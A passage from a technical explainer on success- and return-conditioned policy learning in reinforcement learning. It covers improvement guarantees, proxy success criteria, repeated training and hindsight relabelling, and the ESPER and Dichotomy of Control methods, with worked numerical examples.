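The gambling environment needs a different range because its payoffs run from −15 to 5. The four returns, −15, −6, 1 and 5, become 0, 0.45, 0.8 and 1. In a log of 3,000 trajectories with 1,000 of each action, the large gamble produces about 500 successes, the small gamble 625 and the sure reward 800. The conditioned policy chooses these actions 26%, 32% and 42% of the time. Its average return is about −1.69, compared with −2.17 for the behaviour policy and 1 for the sure reward. The guarantee holds, but the policy still gambles about 58% of the time.

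The bottom of the range affects how far the policy moves. For a single decision, the gain in average return is

variance of the actions' average returns / (overall average return − bottom of the range).

In the gambling environment, the gain is 6.06 / 12.83 = 0.47. If the bottom of the range had been set at −95, the gain would have been 0.07, because the three actions would have had nearly equal success rates. The bottom should therefore be no lower than the worst return that can occur. The top of the range has no effect on the ideal policy, but setting it too high makes successes rarer and wastes data.

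Random labels also add noise. Weighting each trajectory by its rescaled return avoids this noise, and is close to reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates all the actions in a log but gives more weight to the better ones. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar random labelling, in which each state counts as a success with a probability equal to its reward, and shows that the resulting training objective is exactly that of reward-weighted regression.

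Brun and Sun extend the guarantee to rewards that arrive throughout an episode, with or without discounting. They multiply each action's probability by Q/V, where both now measure expected future reward, and prove that no state's value falls. The new policy is then no longer, in general, the distribution of actions given some event, so "act as if you will succeed" stops being a literal description. (Repeating the update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took.)

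### When a different criterion helps

Engineers seldom use faithful labels. More often, they count a trajectory as a success if its return passes a threshold or ranks in the top few per cent. Either rule is a proxy success criterion, because the user cares about the average return. The guarantee then applies only to the proxy, so the average return may rise or fall.

Russo gives an exact formula for the effect. For one decision, with β making the later ones,

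gain with the proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ / I) × alignment.

Ĩ is the action-influence calculated with the proxy's success rates, so the square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions. Alignment is the correlation, over β's actions, between an action's advantage under the proxy and its advantage under the true objective. A proxy does better than faithful labels if its sharper separation of the actions outweighs its imperfect alignment. If the alignment is negative, sharper separation does more harm.

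Applied to the gambling environment, the formula gives these results:

| What counts as success | Share of the log | √(Ĩ / I) | Alignment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faithful label | 64% | 1 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Return above −10 | 83% | 1.5 | 0.81 | −1.60 |
| Return of at least 1 | 67% | 1.8 | 0.91 | −1.38 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 50% | 4.3 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Return of exactly 5 | 17% | 7.4 | −0.81 | −5 |

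Conditioning on exactly 1, which Paster and colleagues use to show that the method fails, is the best criterion in the table. It ranks the actions correctly and separates them widely, so the policy gains more than four times as much as it would with faithful labels. The policy still falls well short of the sure reward.

That good result depends on the sure action happening to return exactly 1. If it returned 1.1 instead, only the small gamble would ever return exactly 1, and the policy would always take it, for an average of −2.5. Small changes in returns can therefore break a criterion that requires one exact return, but this change would not affect a threshold of "at least 1".

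The last row has the highest ratio in the table but the worst result, because the proxy separates the actions sharply and ranks them in the wrong order.

In Russo's larger example, conditioning on passing a reward threshold goes from helpful to harmful as the threshold rises. There are 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy pulls them equally often. One arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and near 1. Over a range of moderate to high thresholds, conditioning on passing the threshold does substantially better than faithful labels. At higher thresholds it starts to favour the volatile arms, and eventually it does worse than the behaviour policy.

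For simplicity, this example gives all 99 ordinary arms the same reward distribution, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) from the middle of Russo's range. The special arm's reward has a Beta(18, 2) distribution. With a success threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes about 92% of the time and an ordinary arm about 30% of the time. The policy's probability of pulling the special arm rises from 1% to 3%, whereas faithful labels would raise it to 1.8%. With a threshold of 0.98, the special arm passes 5% of the time and an ordinary arm 9%, because the ordinary arms produce more near-perfect rewards. The policy's probability of pulling the special arm then falls from 1% to 0.6%.

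Even with the good threshold, the policy still pulls ordinary arms 97% of the time. A better criterion can make a single step several times larger, but the step is still small when the action starts with a probability of 1%.

To check alignment in a real log, an engineer can pick a few important decisions and calculate, for each action, the share of trajectories that met the criterion and the average return. If the actions with the highest shares also have the highest averages, the criterion is probably safe at that decision. An action with a high share but a mediocre average is probably a gamble.

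### Keeping the best few per cent

A percentage cut is a threshold that depends on the log. The best 10% of the casino's visitors are the ten big winners and 90 people who took the voucher, so the policy takes the voucher 90% of the time and averages $99.50. The best 1% are all big winners, so the policy makes the wager every time. The stricter cut produces a worse policy even though the trajectories it keeps have higher returns.

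Researchers in optimisation found the same problem in the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidate solutions, keeps a top percentage and samples more like them. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that when scores are noisy, this procedure optimises a quantile of the scores instead of their average. A quantile is the score that a given share of attempts exceed, so a solution can rank highly because its best attempts are very good, however poor the rest are. Their variant, Proportional CE, optimises the expected value. The two methods differ much as a threshold differs from faithful labels.

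A single success threshold for the whole log also causes trouble when some episodes start in better positions than others. Dambreville (2018), in *Cross-Entropy method*, gives a small example. A coin flip sets x to 0 or 1, the agent sees x and chooses d as 0 or 1, and the reward is 2x + d. Always choosing d = 1 is best and earns an average of 2. But the best 10% of samples all have x = 1, because even a bad choice after a lucky flip earns more than a good choice after an unlucky one. The procedure therefore learns what to do only when x = 1, and its average reward settles at 1.75.

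Setting a separate cutoff for each starting situation would fix this, but Dambreville notes that this becomes impossible when there are many. Faithful labels don't require separate cutoffs. With rewards rescaled from the range 0 to 3, after one step of conditioning the policy always chooses d = 1 when x = 0 and chooses it 60% of the time when x = 1. The average reward rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

### Improvement in a world of chance

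Rawat calls the method's trouble with stochastic environments a fundamental limitation, but Russo proves that the same kind of conditioning never does harm. Both are right because they judge the policy by different standards. Russo compares it with the behaviour policy, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare it with the target return and with the best possible policy.

In their two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1, the action-influence is 1.78, so conditioning improves the success rate by 178%, from 0.18 to 0.50. That is a very large gain for one step of training, but the new rate is still far below the best possible rate of 0.90.

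In a deterministic environment, the gap disappears if the label depends only on what happened in the trajectory. Exact success conditioning then reproduces only the successful trajectories, so the policy always succeeds. Text generation has deterministic transitions, since choosing a word adds it to the text. A language model fine-tuned on correct answers still makes mistakes because of limited data and imperfect training rather than luck in the environment.

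Where chance affects the outcome, only the guarantee of improvement remains, and even that requires a suitable definition of success.

A team can rely on Russo's result if it wants to improve a working system by a safe step and its success criterion faithfully reflects its goal. If the team expects one round of conditioning to produce a finished policy, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' much stricter conditions must hold.

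### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee describes a policy that matches the successful trajectories' action frequencies exactly. Russo bounds the effect of an imperfect fit: the trained policy's success rate differs from the ideal one by at most

√(MΔ / 2),

where Δ is the extra prediction error per trajectory, beyond that of the ideal policy. M is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the successful trajectories did. In deterministic environments M is 1. It can be much larger where luck matters. Commuters who arrived on time mostly met green lights, so a policy that imitates them will meet red lights more often than its training data did, and may have learned little about what to do there.

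In the bandit with nearly equal arms, the ideal gain is 0.00005. Some of that gain is guaranteed to remain only if the error Δ is below 0.000000005, which is too small to expect from a neural network. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bandit, the ideal gain is 0.32, and an error of up to 0.2 would leave the policy no worse than before. Ordinary training error can therefore outweigh the improvement when action-influence is small.

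The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy's choices depend only on the state, so when a log comes from several policies, the state needs to include the full history. Otherwise, an action's success rate partly reflects which policy took it. For example, a clumsy opening in a board game may look strong because the player who favoured it was excellent at endgames. With the full history as the state, the mixture behaves like one policy whose later moves depend on its earlier ones, so the theorem applies.

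Even then, the theorem guarantees an improvement only over the mixture. Suppose half of a log comes from an expert whose action succeeds 90% of the time, and half from a novice whose action succeeds 30% of the time. The mixture succeeds 60% of the time. The conditioned policy takes the expert's action three times out of four and succeeds 75% of the time, which is better than the mixture but worse than the expert. If the expert's policy was already in use, switching to the conditioned policy lowers the success rate from 90% to 75%.

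Eysenbach and colleagues study this problem in agents that learn several goals, each from the combined data. They describe training as first averaging the data from all the goals into one policy, then improving that policy by conditioning on a particular goal. The averaging can reduce performance more than the conditioning improves it. In a simple two-goal example, the final policies earn about 13% less reward than the ones that collected the data. In a navigation task where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, the conditioned policy failed to learn the best route to the less frequent goal.

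Their remedy is to train a second model to imitate the combined data without any goal as input. Dividing the conditioned policy's probabilities by this model's probabilities gives an estimate of how useful each action is for the goal. The program then multiplies the original policy for that goal by this ratio, which removes the averaging. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when they skewed the mix of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy for plain conditioning because the data for those tasks are spread almost evenly.

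## Training repeatedly on the policy's own successes

One round of success conditioning raised the success rate in the two-armed bandit from 0.18 to 0.50, where the best possible rate is 0.90. The new policy can then collect its own trajectories and train again on the successes. In this bandit, the good arm succeeds nine times as often as the bad one, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing it by nine. The success rate reaches 0.82 after the second round and 0.89 after the third.

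Russo left open whether repetition always ends at the best policy. Brun and Sun proved that it does, even in very random environments, as long as the objective stays the same and the first policy sometimes takes the actions the best policy needs. However, a popular procedure that looks almost identical can settle on a poor policy or get worse with every round.

### Why repetition converges

Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, the action's value divided by the average value of its state. After k rounds, the probability is

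π_k(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × [Q₀(s, a) / V₀(s)] × … × [Q_{k−1}(s, a) / V_{k−1}(s)],

where π₀ is the first policy, and Q_j and V_j are the values under the policy after j rounds.

The proof relies on the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1. A state's value never falls between rounds and cannot exceed the best achievable value, so it converges. If one action's value settled 10% above the average for its state, each further round would multiply that action's probability by about 1.1, eventually pushing it past 1. This is impossible, so each state's value must converge to the value of its best available action. Only an optimal policy has this property in every state.

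An action is "available" here if the first policy gave it nonzero probability. An action that starts at zero stays at zero, because each round only multiplies the existing probabilities. The theorem also excludes states from which the first policy never earns any reward, since it has no successes there to imitate.

### How many rounds it takes

With one decision per episode, an action's value does not depend on the policy, so after k rounds each action's weight is its initial probability times the kth power of its value.

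In the gambling environment, faithful labels give the large gamble a value of 0.5, the small gamble 0.625 and the sure reward 0.8. The first round raises the average return to −1.69, and the second to −1.24. The average return becomes positive in the sixth round, and after 19 rounds the policy takes the sure reward 99% of the time. If the bottom of the reward range were −95 instead of −15, reaching 99% would take 125 rounds.

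When the bandit's arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, the policy needs 230 rounds of training to choose the better arm 99% of the time. This raises its success rate from 0.5 to only 0.5049. Slow convergence matters little when two actions are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one barely lowers the success rate.

Brun and Sun turn this into a bound. With one decision per episode, the policy is within ε of the best available value after at most

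min{ log((1 − D) / (Dε)) / log E, log(1/D) / ε }

rounds, where D is the initial probability of the best action and E is the ratio of the best value to the second best. The first expression is usually smaller. The second takes over when the top two values are almost equal and log E is close to zero. In the gambling environment, D is 1/3 and E is 1.28. For an ε of 0.01, or 0.2 in the original units of return, the bound is 22 rounds, while the direct calculation gives 12.

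The bound for longer episodes is much weaker. It applies to discounted problems and grows like (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the problem. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the best first action is worth at least 0.5 in every state, Brun and Sun's explicit formula gives a p of about 98, which is too large to help in planning a training run. This is the worst case, and they expect typical problems to converge faster, but they acknowledge that standard value-based methods have far better guarantees.

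They suggest that the slowness can be an advantage. The policy never changes abruptly, and every action it started with keeps some probability, so each new batch of trajectories still contains information about all of those actions.

### What limited data does

The theorem assumes exact values, which amounts to having unlimited trajectories in every round. The number a real run needs is an open question, but two small calculations show what can go wrong.

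The first concerns rare actions. The policy from before chooses a perfect action once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise succeeds half the time. With exact frequencies, the perfect action's odds double every round and its probability passes 99% in round 17. Suppose instead that each round uses 1,000 trajectories and the new policy copies the frequencies among the successes. The perfect action has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch, and if it is, its probability falls to zero and stays there. It can also vanish in the next few rounds while it is still rare. In total, about 45% of runs lose it. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the action may recover, but the training data still lacks the early successes that should have made it more likely.

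Repeated training can also settle on the worse action when two actions have similar values. In the 0.495/0.505 bandit, the better arm's share should rise by half a percentage point in the first round. With 100 trajectories per round, about 50 succeed, and sampling error moves that share by about seven points up or down. The share changes randomly from round to round until one arm has disappeared. The standard formula for genetic drift, which describes the same process in a small population, gives the worse arm about a 27% chance of taking over. With 1,000 trajectories per round, that chance is negligible.

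These risks are a reason to use large batches early on, when good actions are still rare. Occasionally taking random actions can also help keep any action from disappearing for good.

Each round also needs new trajectories from the latest policy. Filtering the old log a second time selects the same successes, and training on them gives the same policy.

### A success criterion that moves

Repeated training optimises the policy for whatever the success label measures. In the casino, one round of conditioning on $1,000 commits the policy to the wager, and later rounds cannot undo this.

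A percentage cut is harder to judge because its threshold depends on each new batch. Suppose we keep the best 10% of visitors in every round. The wager wins 5% of the time, so if a share w of visitors wager, winners make up 0.05w of the batch. We always keep the winners, and voucher-takers fill the remaining places. The wager's share in the next round is therefore 0.05w / 0.10 = 0.5w. At that rate it falls from 20% to below 1% in five rounds, and the policy approaches the best average of $105.

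If we keep the best 4% instead, the share is multiplied by 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25. The first round raises it from 20% to 25% and lowers the average from $94 to $91.25, a loss that could easily be mistaken for noise. But if we keep using this slightly bad criterion, the policy always makes the wager after eight rounds and averages $50.

### Counting every trajectory as a success at something

Discarding failures is wasteful when successes are rare. If a robot tries to reach one shelf and ends up at another, the attempt still shows how to reach the second shelf. Hindsight relabelling uses such attempts to train a single policy that takes a goal as input, treating each trajectory as a success at reaching whatever it reached. In each round of goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent receives a goal, acts, relabels the result and trains again. Upside-down reinforcement learning does the same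 with returns as goals, and so do versions of the Decision Transformer that collect new data.

The averaging that Eysenbach and colleagues identified in this procedure becomes more damaging with repetition. The two updates can be written side by side for a goal g:

- **Success conditioning, one goal at a time:** π_{k+1}(a | s, g) ∝ π_k(a | s, g) × Q_k(s, a, g)
- **Relabelling:** π_{k+1}(a | s, g) ∝ π̄_k(a | s) × Q̄_k(s, a, g)

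Q is the chance of reaching g after action a, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The bar marks an average over the goals the agent was pursuing when it collected the data. Success conditioning multiplies the policy's previous probabilities for the same goal by Q, so its gains accumulate, whereas relabelling starts each round from the average of the policies for every goal, which dilutes what the policy learned about g in the last round.

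Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give a very small example. There are two actions and two goals, and the agent pursues each goal half the time. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If the first policy chooses at random, the success rates develop as follows:

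| Rounds completed | Success conditioning for each goal | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.520 |
| 12 | 0.598 | 0.520 |

The first round is identical because the policies for the two goals start out the same, so averaging them changes nothing. After that round, the policy for each goal takes the matching action 60% of the time. The average of the two policies still takes each action half the time, so the next round of relabelling has the same starting point and the same result as the first. Starting from the best policy does not help, because its average is also half and half, and a single round lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.52. Larger batches and more rounds do not change the result.

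Štrupl and colleagues also prove, more generally, that relabelling cannot converge to the best policy if two goals require different actions in the same state with one step left and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. The update can make the right action for a goal nearly certain only if the average policy already strongly favours that action or the other actions cannot reach the goal. The average policy cannot strongly favour two different actions, and in this case every action can reach both goals.

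### When each round makes the policy worse

Relabelling stops improving in the two-goal example, but a bandit experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues shows that it can also keep getting worse. The experiment has three actions and three goals, though two of the goals are enough to show why. Only action A can reach the first goal. Action A also reaches the second goal 30% of the time, while action C reaches it 40% of the time.

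Suppose the agent pursues these two goals equally often and starts by taking the best action for each, A for the first and C for the second. Its trajectories contain equal numbers of A and C. Among those that reached the second goal, 3 in 7 used A, so the new policy for that goal takes A 43% of the time. The next batch therefore contains more A than C, and training on it raises A's share for the second goal to 65%. The share reaches 91% after five rounds and approaches 100%. The success rate for the second goal falls from its optimum of 0.40 towards 0.30.

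Success conditioning on the second goal alone does the opposite. If the policy starts with an even mix of A and C, each round multiplies the odds of C by 4/3, and C's share passes 99% in round 16.

In the full experiment, relabelling found the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than they were at the start. The normalised method, which divides out the average policy, found the best policy for each of the three goals. In this one-step problem, the normalised method is equivalent to running success conditioning separately for each goal.

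When a task has several steps, the normalised method needs a further correction because Q̄ is calculated as if the agent will continue with the average policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove convergence for a version that relabels a trajectory only if the policies for the old and new goals were about equally likely to produce it, to within a tolerance ε. The remaining shortfall is at most 2γε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, or 180ε when γ is 0.9. Returns in this analysis cannot exceed 1, so at that γ the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.006. They left this condition out of their main experiments. In a separate test on one navigation task, adding it did not reduce performance.

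Averaging is not always harmful. If the agent visits different states when it pursues different goals, there is nothing to average. If the goals call for similar actions, pooling the data reduces noise. This helps explain why the correction made little difference on the standard benchmark tasks. It helped much more on the data with skewed actions, in which a trained policy's best action appeared only 5% of the time.

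### Why relabelling often works anyway

The success rates in the table depend on the 40% chance that an action reaches the wrong goal. If each action always reached its own goal, Q̄ would be 1 for the right action and 0 for the other. Relabelling would then multiply the wrong action's probability by zero, whatever the average policy was, and find the best policy in one round.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove this for deterministic environments in general in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a first policy that gives every action some probability. They also show that, for any fixed number of rounds and any tolerated loss, the policy stays within that loss of the best policy if the environment has little enough randomness. This supports using relabelling for tasks such as simulated robot control, where chance plays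 a small part.

The result does not guarantee that further rounds help. In their simulation of a random walk between three positions, success peaked after roughly one to three rounds and then slowly declined. With more noise, repetition lowered performance. Stability over unlimited rounds remains an open question in general, but they prove it in two special cases: when episodes can start from every state and goal that matters, and when each of these has only one best action. They also prove it for a version that mixes some random action into every new policy, much as online Decision Transformers do.

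The procedure can be erratic when the environment is far from deterministic. In one constructed environment, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities causes a jump in the success rate after two rounds. So a test in a simulator that is only slightly wrong may be a poor guide to performance in the real environment.

### What to keep fixed between rounds

The two procedures give opposite results because of where each round starts. The policy for a goal keeps its progress only if it learns from trajectories the agent collected while pursuing that goal. A practitioner should therefore keep the goal the same when collecting data, labelling it and using the policy.

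When there is only one goal, the averaging is easy to remove. Eysenbach and colleagues note that always asking for the outcome the user wants is enough, even if the training data also include relabelled examples of other outcomes. A feedback-conditional language model does this when it generates new answers only under positive feedback. In return conditioning, the equivalent is asking for the same return in every round. Some implementations of upside-down reinforcement learning instead raise the target as the best recent returns improve, and train mainly on those high-return trajectories.

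Štrupl and colleagues show that this preference for high returns can help or hurt. If the only returns are 0 and 1, the stored data gradually fill with trajectories in which the policy was conditioned on a return of 1 and achieved it, and the procedure becomes the convergent one. If high returns are rare and attempts at them often end badly, the same preference can move the policy away from moderate returns that are worth more on average.

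With several goals, the simplest safe method is to keep a trajectory only if it reached the goal the agent was pursuing. Štrupl and colleagues prove that this filter turns relabelling into reward-weighted regression, which converges. However, an agent that reaches its intended goal 2% of the time discards 98% of its trajectories. Normalising by the average policy uses more of the data but requires a second model. Plain relabelling is reasonable for the first few rounds in a nearly deterministic environment, when almost every attempt misses its goal and the filter would leave little to learn from. The engineer should then track the success rate for each goal separately, since a gain on a common goal can hide a loss on a rare one in the overall rate. Once intended successes are common enough, the engineer should switch to the filter.

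The definition of success should also stay the same. A fixed threshold or faithful labels on a fixed scale meet this requirement, but a percentage cut does not. If the definition has to change partway through, the guarantee restarts from that round, with the current policy as the new first policy. Any action the policy has lost by then remains unavailable.

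## Conditioning on outcomes with the chance removed

An engineer can remove the luck from the gambling environment's log by relabelling it. Suppose the log has 3,000 trajectories, 1,000 for each action. About half of the large gambles won, which is also how often a large gamble will win in future. The engineer groups the trajectories by action and replaces each one's return with its group's average, which is −5 for the large gamble, −2.5 for the small gamble and 1 for the sure reward. A return-conditioned policy trained on the new labels always takes the sure reward when the target is 1, because only those trajectories have that label. It earns 1, compared with an average of −0.17 under the original labels. When the target is −5, it always takes the large gamble and averages −5.

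### What the conditioning variable may reveal

Paster and colleagues state the general rule behind this example. It applies to any statistic of a trajectory, meaning any summary calculated from it, such as its return, its last state or the group it belongs to. A policy conditioned on a value of the statistic reliably achieves that value if and only if the statistic is environment-independent. A statistic is environment-independent if learning its value does not change the odds of what happens next for someone who already knows the history and the action.

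Write z for the statistic's value and h_t for the history up to and including the state at step t. The condition is

P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

In the gambling environment, grouping trajectories by action leaves the odds of winning unchanged, since large gambles win half the time both overall and within their group. Grouping by return changes the odds for small gambles, which win half the time overall but always win among the trajectories that returned 1.

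The proof multiplies out the probability of a trajectory within a group:

P(τ | z) = ∏ P(a_t | h_t, z) × ∏ P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z).

The conditioned policy reproduces the first product because it learned those action frequencies in training. The environment determines the second, and its probabilities don't depend on the value of z the user asked for. If the condition holds, those probabilities match the group's, so the policy produces the same mixture of trajectories and earns the same average return. If the condition fails at some step, the group contains luck that the policy cannot reproduce, though the averages may still agree by accident. For example, when an action gives a return of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, a policy conditioned on 1 averages 1 but receives exactly 1 only a third of the time.

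A statistic breaks the rule only if it reveals chance events that have not yet happened. It is allowed to reflect earlier ones, because the policy can see them in the history. Every statistic satisfies the rule in a deterministic environment, so the near-deterministic benchmarks that researchers first used showed little sign of the problem.

Sometimes the log already contains a suitable statistic, such as which policy produced each trajectory. If that policy was chosen before the episode began, its identity is independent of later chance events. In the earlier example, half the log came from an expert who succeeds 90% of the time and half from a novice who succeeds 30% of the time, and conditioning on success gave a policy that succeeded 75% of the time. If the engineer instead labels every trajectory, failures included, with the success rate of the policy that produced it and conditions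 on 0.9, the learned policy copies only the expert and succeeds 90% of the time.

### How ESPER finds the groups

Most logs do not come with such labels, and in a long episode almost every sequence of actions is unique, so grouping by action leaves one trajectory per group. ESPER, short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations", is Paster and colleagues' method for learning the groups. It has three phases:

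1. **Cluster the trajectories.** A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to one of a set of clusters. An action predictor then tries to predict the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, while a dynamics model tries to predict each next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters to help the action predictor and hinder the dynamics model.
2. **Average the returns.** Another network learns the average return of each cluster. In practice it also sees the first state and action, and it can estimate the remaining return at every step.
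3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, in place of the return that actually occurred.

In the first phase, the clustering network and the action predictor minimise

−β_act log p(a_t | s_t, z) + β_adv log p(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z),

where β_act and β_adv are weights that the engineer sets. The dynamics model minimises −log p(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z), so it pulls against the second term.

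Suppose the next state in the gambling environment shows whether a gamble won. The three actions are equally common, so without clusters the action predictor's average loss is log 3, or 1.10. Clustering by action reduces this to zero. The dynamics model still can't predict whether a gamble won, so its loss on each gamble is log 2, or 0.69. If the clusters also separated winners from losers, the dynamics model's loss would fall to zero, which would raise the clustering network's loss by 0.69 × β_adv for every gamble. The action predictor's loss was already zero, so nothing would offset this increase. The action predictor is necessary too, because without it the clustering network could put everything in a single cluster, which would never help the dynamics model.

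Paster and colleagues tested whether the penalty matters by training several agents on this task with different settings. Agents whose clusters improved the dynamics model's predictions more got lower returns.

### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

They tested the method on two games as well as the gambling environment. In Connect Four, the opponent usually played well but had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. Part of the log came from a policy that always played in that column, which wins when the opponent doesn't block it. The rest came from a policy that mostly chose the move it estimated to be best. In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The log for this game mixed random play with an expert's.

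The comparison included Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that estimates action values and keeps them low where data are scarce. The table gives each method's best average result, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. The highest possible average in every task is 1.

| Task | Steps in the log | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
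| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.99 (0.03) |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.81 (0.06) |

The average score of 0.80 for return conditioning in Connect Four conflicts with Paster and colleagues' own text, where the method's best average is 0.2, or a win rate of 60%. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so an average of 0.80 would mean winning about 90% of games.

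The reweighting formula is not enough to determine whether 0.8 or 0.2 is right, because return conditioning's average depends on how many of the logged games the rightmost-column policy played. For example, if that policy wins a fifth of its games and the other policy wins all of its own, return conditioning would average 0.8 when the rightmost-column policy played 42% of the logged games and 0.2 when it played 83%. ESPER does better than return conditioning in both cases, but it remains unclear whether return conditioning beats CQL on this task.

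ESPER's lead over CQL is large in Connect Four. In the game 2048, the lead is 0.11, less than twice the standard error for three runs, so it could be noise.

ESPER also followed its targets much more closely. Depending on the target, its average return in the gambling environment ranged from −5 to 1, and it won between 30% and 80% of its 2048 games. The average returns it learned in 2048 were near the win rates of the two policies that produced the log. This suggests it learned to tell the expert's games from the random policy's, even when the random policy happened to win. Return conditioning could not tell them apart, and its win rate stayed near 60% as the log grew from a small fraction of its full size to five million steps.

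### Dichotomy of Control

ESPER's dynamics model predicts only states, so its penalty does not cover luck that affects only the reward. Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control (DoC), covers luck in both states and rewards. It conditions the policy on a latent variable, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the future part of the trajectory. In most of their experiments, the latent variable has 128 numbers and summarises the next 20 steps.

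With z now standing for the latent variable, Yang and colleagues train the policy and the encoder to minimise

−Σ log π(a_t | h_t, z)

subject to two constraints at every step:

MI(r_t ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1} ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0.

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity improves predictions of another. It is zero only when knowing the first doesn't help predict the second. The latent variable may therefore contain information about what the agent will do, but it must not improve predictions of the next reward or state made from the history and the action.

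Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so Yang and colleagues use a contrastive loss. A scoring network, f, receives the history, the action and the latent variable, together with a reward and a next state. Some of these outcomes really followed the action, and others are random draws from elsewhere in the log. The network learns to give the real ones higher scores. The penalty on the encoder is

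β × [f(real outcome) − log(average of exp f over random outcomes)].

In the casino, f can learn from the action alone that a wager never pays $105, and the encoder can't prevent that. But if the latent variable also reveals which wagers won, f can use it to identify $1,000, rather than $0, as the real outcome of a winning wager. The encoder can lower the penalty by removing that information from the latent variable.

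When the policy is in use, the program chooses a value of z using two further networks trained on the same log. One learns which latent values are common from a given starting state, and the other learns V(z), the average return of the trajectories with a given latent value. The program samples many values, picks the one with the highest V(z) and keeps it for the whole episode, so the user never has to choose a target return. In the casino, V(z) is $105 for the voucher and $50 for the wager, so the program takes the voucher.

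Sampling has to be thorough enough to find rare behaviour. In the two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1, the behaviour policy takes the good action a tenth of the time, so there is a 12% chance that 20 samples would miss it and a 0.5% chance that 50 would. For an action that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, similar confidence would require several thousand samples.

### The consistency theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that a DoC policy is consistent, meaning that its true average return equals V(z) for every latent value z that occurs in the log. The proof is the same as the one above for environment-independent statistics, except that the second product also includes random rewards.

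The theorem assumes that chance events follow the same probabilities in the log as in the environment where the policy will act. It also assumes perfect training, so that V(z) is the exact average for its group. A small group can have a high average by luck. If only ten casino visitors had made the wager, the chance that two or more of them won would be about 9%. In that case, the wager group would average at least $200, and the program would choose it. With 200 wagers, the chance that the group's average exceeds $105 is less than one in 1,000. Because the program searches for the highest V(z), it tends to choose groups whose averages are overestimated, so an engineer should check how many trajectories support the chosen value.

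### Why a general limit on information does not work

Many of the other methods that condition on a latent summary of the future restrict it with a penalty borrowed from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a short code. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the encoder's output for a trajectory and a prior that depends only on the starting state. It limits the total information about the future in the latent variable. Yang and colleagues call the choice of β a "lose-lose" trade-off. With β at 1 or above, the policy does not learn distinct behaviours, and with a smaller β the latent variable retains information about chance.

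A short calculation shows where the trade-off comes from. Let A be the information that the latent variable carries about the agent's actions, given the history at each step, and let C be the information it carries about chance events. With an ideal policy and prior, the prediction loss falls by A and the variational penalty equals β(A + C). Leaving out constants, the two methods minimise:

- **Variational penalty:** −(1 − β)A + βC
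- **Dichotomy of Control:** −A + βC

Under the variational penalty, encoding information about actions has no net benefit once β reaches 1. At β = 0.1, it has a clear benefit, but the penalty only weakly discourages information about chance. With DoC, β can be as large as necessary without discouraging information about actions.

Information about chance often enters the latent variable through later actions. Suppose half of the casino's winners order champagne. A latent variable that records the order helps to predict those visitors' actions, but it also reveals that their wagers won. These visitors average $1,000, so a program that seeks the highest value picks this group, makes the wager and averages $50. Under DoC's constraints, the latent variable can represent only something like "make the wager, and order champagne if it wins", which has the correct value of $50.

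The variational method does not always fail, because an ideal encoder could separate the two kinds of information even at a small β. In the two-armed bandit, it did about as well as DoC when ε was small, but its results depended on the choice of β when ε was near 0.5.

### Results with slippery ice and noisy robots

Yang and colleagues ran each experiment with five seeds, and in the bandit DoC came close to the best possible reward for every ε. This result helps to distinguish two explanations of why conditioning fails. Russo attributes the failures in both Paster's and Yang's papers to a success criterion that does not match the objective. This is right for the gambling environment and for the long shot with a 1% chance of 100. In the bandit, however, success is the objective, and conditioning on it fell short of the best possible rate because the behaviour policy had strongly favoured the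 bad action. DoC gives each action its own latent value and compares their averages, so how often the behaviour policy took each action does not matter.

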